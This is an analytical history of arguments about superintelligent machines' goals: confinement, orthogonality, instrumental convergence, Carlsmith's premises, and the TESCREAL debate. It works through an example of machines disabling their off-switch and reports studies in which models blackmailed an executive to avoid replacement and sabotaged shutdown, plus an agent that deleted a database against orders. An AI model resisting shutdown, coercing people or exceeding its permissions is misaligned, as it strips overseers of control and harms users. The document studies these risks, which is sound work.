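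If people couldn't be sure of a machine's motives, they might try locking it up. Vinge reports that Eric Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge disagreed, citing his comparison to a fast-thinking prisoner. A confined machine is useful only if people act on what it tells them. Mathematicians could safely ask it for proofs, which they can check step by step. A government that asked it for economic advice would have to trust it much more, and the advice might include steps that helped the machine escape.

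Yudkowsky tested this idea from 2002 onwards by playing a confined AI in typed conversations with volunteers determined not to let it out. By his account, he persuaded three out of five to let the AI out. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge his arguments, and the volunteers knew they weren't releasing a real machine. The result shows some determined people will change their minds, but it is weak evidence about how a real guard would behave.

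Vinge rejected both confinement and built-in rules, and put his remaining hope in "initial conditions". He wrote that people would start the process, which he compared to an avalanche, and might be able to influence its course, though he admitted that the right way to do so might not be clear.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky at first thought that superintelligent machines would need no nudge toward good values. In "Staring into the Singularity", written in 1996 when he was 17, he urged people to create superintelligence as soon as possible. He thought humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, which could deal with all other problems. By his later account, he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what was truly right and then do it. This view was even more optimistic than Moravec's, because the machines wouldn't need to inherit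 any values from people.

The argument fails at "and then do it" because a mind could know the facts about right and wrong, if there are any, without caring about them. People who don't believe in objective morality still want their children to live, so the young Yudkowsky was also mistaken to think that, without such facts, nothing would be lost whatever the machines did.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build advanced AI. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he argued that designers would have to make benevolence the machine's goal, and he was still fairly confident that they could. He argued that people resent taking orders because their ancestors competed for status, and that a machine would have no such resentment unless somebody built it in. According to Burden, the machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would use experience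 to refine its idea of what that meant.

In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful machine should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever those wishes agreed. The idea resembles Good's plan to ask the machine about ethics, except that the machine would work out what people value. Burden notes that Yudkowsky left many questions open, such as how much agreement is necessary. Yudkowsky now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

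He had lost his early confidence by 2008, when he published "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk." There he stressed that a machine without human instincts would lack kindness as well as resentment. Even if it didn't hate people, it could destroy them because it had another use for their atoms.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making happiness their basic goal. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine might fill space with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly mistake a microscopic picture for a happy person. He was surely right that the machine would know the difference, but it might still aim to make the pictures if its training had rewarded it for smiles.

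### Different goals, the same methods

Philosophers and computer scientists turned these worries into two general claims. Bostrom gave both their usual names in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" and developed them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

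*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that machines pursuing a goal would also tend to improve themselves and resist changes to that goal.

Suppose two equally intelligent machines have different goals, one to find prime numbers and the other to restore paintings. Each can find 100 primes or restore 100 paintings a year for ten years, but there is a 50% chance that its owners will switch it off after the first year. Each machine could spend half of the first year disabling its switch. It could also spend half of that year acquiring equipment that doubles its output from then on.

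| Plan | Items in first year | Items in later years, if it keeps running | Chance that it keeps running | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just work | 100 | 900 | 50% | 550 |
| Disable the switch | 50 | 900 | 100% | 950 |
| Get more equipment | 50 | 1,800 | 50% | 950 |
| Do both | 0 | 1,800 | 100% | 1,800 |

The two machines have different goals, as the orthogonality thesis allows, but both do best by disabling the switch and getting more equipment. Neither hates its owners or wants power for its own sake. The owners could watch for tampering and shut down any machine they caught before it finished an item. Even then, a machine would do better by disabling the switch and getting more equipment than by just working, unless the chance of getting caught was above about 69%.

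The owners might instead give the machine credit for every shutdown it accepts. Burden describes work by Nate Soares and others showing that no amount of credit solves the problem. After a year of just working, a machine in the example can expect to finish 900 more items. It will resist a shutdown if the credit is worth less than 900 to it, and misbehave until the owners switch it off if the credit is worth more.

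At exactly 900, the machine has no preference, but it has a reason to gamble. Suppose a reckless method is equally likely to produce 2,000 items or none. The machine can try the method and, if it fails, provoke a shutdown and collect the 900. This brings it 1,450 on average, far more than careful work.

### Doubts about both claims

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Ratio* (2022) that the case for danger uses two meanings of intelligence. A machine that could outwit people at everything would have general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about whether its goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about a narrower skill, finding means to given ends. A machine with only that skill might keep a foolish goal forever, but it might not be able to take over the world.

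But thinking about your goals must start from something you already care about. A woman who gives up her career to look after her father does so because she loves him. The painting machine could examine its goals just as carefully but judge them only by whether they led to more restored paintings. Reflection might improve some machines' values, but there is no obvious reason it would lead them all to care about people.

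A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis covers which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Developers don't choose a machine's goals at random, just as writers don't fill books with random letters. The thesis is a good answer to the young Yudkowsky, who expected intelligence to bring good values by itself, but a much weaker answer to Moravec, who expected people to teach machines their values.

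The example of instrumental convergence assumes that each machine wants as many items as possible over ten years and cares about nothing else. A machine that wanted only this year's 100 items would simply do its work. Burden points out that people aren't obviously trying to maximise anything, so human-level intelligence doesn't require maximising.

Limited goals don't always remove the danger. Bostrom imagined a machine whose task is to make a million paperclips and then stop. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for counting them again. But this would happen only if the machine valued every tiny increase in certainty. A machine that needed only 99% certainty would count the paperclips a few times and stop.

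In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the claim, asking what agents would tend to do if their desires were chosen at random. He found that they would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires and keeping their options open. He found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the list gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

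Gallow's result counts against the idea that nearly every possible goal would lead a machine to grab resources. It is less reassuring about the goals companies actually give AI agents. An agent told to make money, for example, benefits from having more money and staying switched on.

### Carlsmith's premises beside Moravec's

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, set out the later argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability of each of six premises by 2070, assuming the ones before it were true. The table lists simplified versions of these premises, followed by two of Moravec's that Carlsmith doesn't use.

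| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Moravec's view |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable machines that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | Shared |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Shared |
| It is much harder to build machines that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% | Mostly denied, because machines will inherit human values and built-in laws |
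| Some of these machines seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Expected only once machines in space have escaped supervision |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | Shared |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Denied, because the machines are humanity's heirs |
| Machines displace people even if they are benevolent | Not used | Central |
| Growth protects civilisation from other disasters | Not used | Central |

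Carlsmith's estimates multiply to about 5%, though he later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The most important addition is the third premise, which replaces Moravec's assumption about inherited values with a difficult engineering problem. Changing only the estimate for this premise to 10% would lower the total to about 1.3%, and changing it to 95% would raise the total to about 12%. These are guesses, but they show how much of the disagreement about extinction is about whether people can give machines the right goals.

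Carlsmith also drops the argument from competition, which doesn't depend on machines having bad goals. People who worry about gradual disempowerment have since revived it, but unlike its earlier proponents, they regard the result as a disaster.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares treat something like Carlsmith's third premise as almost certain. They argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. A computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model behaves well in training, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the model has.

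Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave people a liking for sugar and sex, which used to go along with survival and children. People now use artificial sweeteners and contraception. They know what evolution selected them for, and most don't care. A machine trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something that merely went along with helpfulness during training, and pursue it without people once it could.

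Platt compared a machine's first program to a child's DNA to argue that its values would last. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that creatures can drift far from the process that made them. They add that a superhuman machine with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from correcting it, so engineers would have to succeed on the first attempt. They want an international agreement to stop people from building such a machine.

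The philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers have far more control than evolution did. They can choose what a model learns from, test it in strange situations and retrain it if they don't like what it does. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, complained that its argument depends on a sudden leap in machines' abilities but that it doesn't do enough to defend this assumption. If abilities grow more gradually, developers can learn from the mistakes of weaker models.

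The critics are right that the comparison doesn't justify near certainty. Evolution didn't fail completely, since most people still want children and love the ones they have. But developers can't test a model by giving it a real chance to take over the world. A model that behaved well only because it was weak might pass all their tests. If so, learning from weaker models would help less than Collier hopes.

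### Evidence from language models

Language models provide a partial test of Moravec's assumption because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. They have picked up a good deal of human moral judgement. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answers to 50 dilemmas in his *New York Times* column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than his.

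This is strong evidence against the old fear that machines would be too literal-minded to understand what people mean by harm. A current model would easily recognise a visitor without a Solarian accent as human. But the raters judged advice, and a model that gives good advice may not act on it, just as people don't always follow their own.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Five leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. Some noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

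The researchers had arranged the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. A model might also treat such a neat plot as fiction, but Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably a test. This difference makes it harder to learn a model's values from tests.

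In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether models would allow a computer to shut down while they were working on it. Its researchers gave the models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the shutdown would come before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then changed the instructions to say more clearly that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped.

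Their result suggests that o3 was confused about its instructions and had no strong drive to survive. It doesn't completely refute instrumental convergence, which predicts that a machine will resist shutdown to finish its task, whether or not it has such a drive. But a machine as single-minded as the ones in the example above would have kept working whatever its instructions said.

Agents have also disobeyed instructions outside the laboratory. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The incident shows that a model can understand an order and still act against it for no good reason, though nothing suggests that the agent was seeking power.

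Jan Betley and colleagues showed in a January 2026 *Nature* study how easily training can damage what a model has learned. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, this didn't happen.

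A model's training text describes villains as well as decent people, and this model seems to have learned to act like a villain from a narrow kind of bad behaviour. This supports the fear that inherited values are fragile. It also offers some hope, because if a model's bad habits are connected, its good ones may be too, and training it to be honest in one area might make it more honest in others.

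Anthropic doesn't assume that its models have inherited the right values. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, the company explains which values it wants the model to have and why, much as a parent might. But it also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values for now, in case training has gone wrong in ways nobody has noticed. If training has gone well, Claude may sometimes have to accept correction from people whose judgement is worse than its own.

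## How the ideas spread and how historians explain them

Many of the people who now argue about machines' goals learned the question from Good, Vinge or Moravec, and written records document much of how the ideas spread. Historians and critics disagree about how to interpret this history. Some see a religious hope expressed in scientific language and others see a continuation of eugenics, while Luke Muehlhauser saw arguments that many people had helped to develop.

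### Magazines, laboratories and books

Scientists and science-fiction writers borrowed from each other from the beginning. In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), the people of a distant planet ask a thinking machine to design a better one, and it improves itself faster and faster. Two years later, Campbell took over the magazine *Astounding*, where he published Asimov's robot stories and Williamson's "With Folded Hands". The magazine, later renamed *Analog*, printed Moravec's 1976–78 essay in 1979. Good's 1962 essay on machines that design machines also appeared in an informal outlet, *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what its editors called "partly-baked ideas".

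It is often hard to tell who got an idea from whom. Moravec's essay mentions Turing and von Neumann and has detailed references on squid, birds and electronics, but it names neither Good nor Butler. He may have read Good without citing him, heard the argument from colleagues at Stanford, or worked it out for himself. Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineer in Canada, clearly used Good's 1965 paper when he wrote "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974). He repeats Good's opening sentence about human survival, changing only "depends" to "may depend".

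The table lists some of the better-documented cases.

| Reader | What they read | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| Lukasiewicz, 1974 | Good | He repeats Good's opening sentence |
| Minsky, 1984 | Williamson, Clarke, Vinge and D. F. Jones | He discusses their stories in an afterword to Vinge's *True Names* |
| Hanson, mid-1980s | Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in draft | Drexler showed it to him |
| Vinge, 1993 | Good and Moravec | He quotes Good and lists *Mind Children* as a reference |
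| Yudkowsky, 1990s | Vinge | He recalled the page that decided what he would do with his life |
| Joy, 2000 | Kurzweil and Moravec | He quotes both |

Ideas crossed freely between fiction and research. In his afterword, Minsky, one of the founders of AI, used fiction to explain what could go wrong with his field. He warned that people who let a powerful servant choose its own methods invite accidents, and that they don't know their own wishes well enough to state them. His examples were Williamson's humanoids, the computers in Jones's *Colossus* and Clarke's *2001*, and a character in Vinge's own story.

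In the 1980s the ideas reached a larger public. *Omni*, a glossy magazine of science and fiction, printed Vinge's first article on the singularity and the interview in which Shannon compared people to dogs. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children*, and MIT Press published Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990.

### The Extropian list and what grew out of it

From 1991, many of these readers could talk every day on the Extropian mailing list. The Extropians, whose best-known thinker was Max More, wanted people to use technology to live indefinitely, become more intelligent and settle space. Hanson joined at the start, along with friends from Project Xanadu, an early attempt to build a worldwide library of linked documents. Bostrom joined in the mid-1990s, and Yudkowsky took part as a teenager. The email digest in which Moravec answered Hanson in 1993 came from this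 list.

Its early years are badly documented because subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions private. *AI Risk & Opportunity* dates the start of the public record to 1998. A reader pointed out that an online archive also had messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. For the first half of the 1990s, historians have to rely on stray copies and the memories of people who already knew which ideas had become famous.

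The later steps are clearer. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They hoped to make transhumanism, the project of improving people through technology, more academically respectable than it was on the list. The same year Hanson collected the replies to Vinge. Yudkowsky thought More's contribution underestimated how different from humans an AI might be, and started writing his own essay. By 2000 it had grown into a long plan for designing an AI. That May he discussed a new organisation with two supporters at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology group, and in July he founded the Singularity Institute. Good had proposed a similar association thirty years earlier.

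Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2006 the investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $100,000, and Yudkowsky began writing the blog posts that later became the core of the online forum LessWrong. Some people in these circles helped start the companies that now build AI. Thiel and others joined Elon Musk and Sam Altman to start OpenAI, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a 2023 Truthdig article by the philosopher Émile Torres. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that study threats to humanity, was an early investor in DeepMind.

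### Robots and the end of the world

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, compares popular books about the future by roboticists and AI researchers with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. According to Geraci, the faithful in the religious writing feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly one, and expect God to transform them so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds the same pattern in the robotics and AI books, which present it as science.

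Moravec fits the pattern well, with his complaints about protein, his hope that mind would fill the universe and his proposed operation for leaving the body behind. Kurzweil's union of people and machines also fits. But Good's zombie world does not resemble heaven, Warwick expected machines to treat people as livestock, and Joy wanted development stopped. Even Moravec leaves out the Last Judgement, since survival in his future depends on computing efficiently rather than on being righteous.

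Burden notes that Martin Rees also likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. A briefing from CTNS, a centre for theology and science, quotes the theologian William Grassie, who called the singularity movement "a kind of secular religion". *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) still relies on Geraci's account of Moravec and Kurzweil.

A prediction can resemble an apocalyptic prophecy and still be true. In 1944, a prediction that a single bomb would soon destroy a city would have sounded like prophecy, and it would have been correct. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, because people may accept a forecast that promises to save them from death on weaker evidence than they would normally demand. But determining whether Moravec was wrong about the brain's computing power still requires checking his figures.

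It is also difficult to show that religion caused the resemblance. In an earlier paper, Geraci tried to do so by comparing the United States and Japan. He argued that American researchers, influenced by Christian ideas of salvation, were drawn to minds without bodies, while Japanese researchers, influenced by Buddhism and Shinto, preferred humanoid robots. This comparison is better evidence than a likeness between stories, because it involves a difference that religion might explain. But the difference might also have economic causes. The American military paid for much of the early research on AI, whereas Japan had large manufacturers that already built robots and an ageing population that robots might help.

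David Noble, a historian of technology, started much further back in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who thought the practical arts could help people recover the perfection Adam had lost. Noble followed this hope through medieval monks, Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to nuclear weapons, space flight and AI, where Moravec is one of his examples. He drew heavily on what inventors and their admirers wrote about their aims. He believed dreams of transcendence had led engineers to neglect what ordinary people needed.

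Noble's quotations show that many inventors had religious hopes, but not that technology depended on them. For the people who built sewers and wrote payroll programs, paying customers were reason enough. Europeans also explained almost everything they did in religious terms for a thousand years, so a historian could probably find similar remarks from farmers and soldiers. Noble's history is more convincing as an explanation of why a roboticist's talk of leaving the body sounded familiar to so many readers.

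In a 2008 essay on millennial thinking, the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, accepted part of the religious comparison. He agreed that dreams of paradise and fears of doom distort people's judgement of new technologies, but he thought people could learn to correct for this and that some of the dangers were real. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan answers Torres's harsher charge that atheists invented transhumanism as a "new, secular religion" because they missed the comforts of the old kind. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. This is a fair answer to the insult, but it doesn't explain why some of these atheists expected a new body and eternal life, which is what interested Geraci.

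### From eugenics to the AI companies?

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, proposed a different ancestry in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a "bundle" of seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, its first organised form
- singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming and should be a good one
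- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through space
- Rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky's writings
- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously

Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most kinds of mental work, come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that the movement's racism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread among those building AGI, and that companies use talk of "safety" to avoid being held to account. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics and then look for their features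 in these ideals. The first wave tried to control who had children, and the second relies on genetic technology and parents' choices.

Much of their evidence concerns individuals. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. In a message to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the message in 2023 after Torres found it, though Torres complains in Truthdig that he never withdrew the claim about race and intelligence.

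The early texts give this theory mixed support. Good's idea of breeding geniuses is eugenics, and eugenicists needed a single scale of intelligence like his to rank people. But breeding was only his fallback, and his argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on it. Moravec saw no future in genetic engineering and expected machines to surpass all humans, so differences between people hardly mattered to his forecast.

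Even a direct line of descent would not show whether the arguments are sound. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and doctors still use correlation to find out which drugs work. The history matters more for the other part of the theory, about prejudice in the AI industry today, but evidence about how companies hire people and whom their products harm would be more useful than the history.

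Torres's definition of the group is also a problem, because it counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList". One person linked only to transhumanism and cosmism and another linked only to effective altruism and longtermism would both qualify, although they may share no beliefs. In practice the movements overlap a lot, and all seven labels arguably fit Bostrom. But the definition lets a critic use what one member wrote as evidence about another who has never agreed with it.

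Brennan's main complaint is similar. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of advanced AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen considers developing it a moral duty. Brennan accepts that both men start from the same unusual premises, such as that minds descended from humanity could spread across the stars. He thinks the acronym can help outsiders notice these premises. Republicans and Democrats also share premises, such as that voters should choose their leaders, but nobody concludes that they want the same things. Members of the Extropian list also disagreed with each other, since Yudkowsky expected a runaway and More didn't.

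Torres argues that optimists and pessimists about AI belong to the same movement, because both regard advanced technology as the way to utopia. Torres adds that the pessimists fear extinction chiefly because it would prevent trillions of future lives. Brennan answers that most people who worry about AI expect it within decades, so they could be just as worried if they cared only about people alive today. Brennan seems right about the worry itself, though concern for future people could still affect how much someone would sacrifice to prevent extinction.

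Hughes also wrote a reply with Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University. "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" accuses the critics of blaming a Silicon Valley cabal for a set of very different philosophies, and calls for a left-wing futurism. They were still making this case in 2025, in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*. Hughes himself is evidence for the argument, because he has spent decades in transhumanist organisations and his politics are far from Thiel's. But the word "conspiracy" is unfair. As one reader objected, the overlaps between these groups are obvious, and putting people in an unflattering category doesn't accuse them of plotting.

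The forum post *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology* applies the critics' method to their own argument, tracing their talk of millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. If an idea's ancestry could discredit it, it would also discredit the critics' argument.

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideology just as important in explaining the race to AGI. One could test this by comparing companies whose founders came out of these circles with companies whose founders did not. If both kinds pursue AGI equally hard, money probably explains most of the race. The founders' beliefs may still explain why some of the earliest companies chose such an ambitious goal when few investors thought it would pay.

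### The same argument, again and again

Muehlhauser compiled his timeline of early ideas about AI risk in 2012, when he was running the Singularity Institute. He concluded that these ideas grew and changed as they passed between many people over many decades, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men". He told a sceptical reader that such a history could show how often people reach the same conclusions independently.

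The people on his timeline include a Victorian novelist, a Czech playwright and several mathematicians, and they had different politics and hopes. That is a problem for any theory that explains the whole tradition by one religion or ideology. Butler, for example, wanted to destroy the machines, and he wrote twenty years before Galton coined the word "eugenics".

Differences between the scenarios do not show that they arose independently. Of the timeline's thirteen dated entries up to 1993, three belong to Good. One belongs to Lukasiewicz, who copied Good's sentence, one to Turing, who had worked with Good, and one to Vinge, who quotes Good at length. Four more begin with a play, a story or a novel, and scientists read fiction too. So far fewer than thirteen people came up with the central argument on their own, though nobody knows exactly how many.

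The forecasts were not all independent either. When Muehlhauser later examined a collection of 65 published predictions of human-level AI, he found that 18 came from a "tight-knit" group of 1990s futurists who met on the Extropian list and similar ones or corresponded with people who did. If those 18 predictions gave similar dates, they would not count as 18 separate pieces of evidence. He also warned that the institute's contractors had assembled the collection and might have found different predictions if they had known different people.

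Another reader called the timeline "cherry picked" because it left out everyone who doubted the danger. Muehlhauser asked for examples of such critics from before 1993. The reader replied that nobody bothers to refute an idea before it becomes popular. Both have a point. A list of people who had an idea can't show how many others considered it and dismissed it, and people seldom write about ideas they dismiss.

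Even if several writers reached these ideas independently, their agreement would be limited evidence for the ideas, which would still need checking. Inventors in many countries have designed perpetual-motion machines without copying one another, and all of them were wrong. People often make the same mistake because they start from the same intuition. Someone who has seen clever people outwit less clever ones may easily conclude that a cleverer machine would outwit everyone.

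### Why most AI researchers paid little attention

Few AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s joined this discussion. They were worried about their field's credibility and unlikely to welcome a colleague who predicted that robots would inherit the universe. Earlier forecasts had already embarrassed them, and by about 1973 most had stopped predicting that human-level machines would arrive soon. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been on the border of respectability, and "therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984, during a commercial boom in AI, he chaired a panel of senior researchers who warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a collapse of confidence in the field.

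Researchers also had reason to be cautious because they feared losing funding. The US government had cancelled its funding for machine translation after an unfavourable report in 1966, and the British government ended support for AI research at most universities after the Lighthill report of 1973. Moravec wrote in 1978 that early researchers had commonly suspected their computers were far too small, but that the idea had since been "swept under the rug". He blamed wishful thinking and a fear that saying so would make AI look impractical and reduce its funding. Moravec was arguing for bigger computers, so he had an interest in this explanation, and he was writing about hardware, not the fate of humanity. But researchers who were afraid to admit that their computers were too small had even more reason not to describe machines as a threat to humanity.

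The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, yet researchers still said little about superhuman machines, so funding can't be the whole explanation. Most of the new money went into expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. One that helped configure computer orders saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers could build a career on such programs without taking a view on AI's long-term future.

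The belief that such machines were remote only partly explains why researchers ignored the subject. Some of the founders of AI had expected human-level machines within a few decades, but apart from a few people like Good and Minsky, they showed little interest in how to control them. Others accepted the argument but doubted its premise. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and critic of AI, was not convinced that anyone would create artificial intelligence, but he wrote in 1987 that if anyone did, superintelligence might follow swiftly and bring "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history".

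The books were easy for professionals to ignore because they mixed engineering with immortality and giant squid and lacked the experiments or proofs that a technical journal would have required. Kirkus Reviews (1988) praised Moravec as "a highly knowledgeable and creative talent" and found "a lot of sci-fi fun and games" in *Mind Children*. Its reviewer described robot stand-ins for travellers and glasses that stop their wearer getting lost, and assured readers that "the robots won't take over", although Moravec had written that humans' artificial offspring would usurp them. Brad Leithauser took the book's argument more seriously in his *New Yorker* review.
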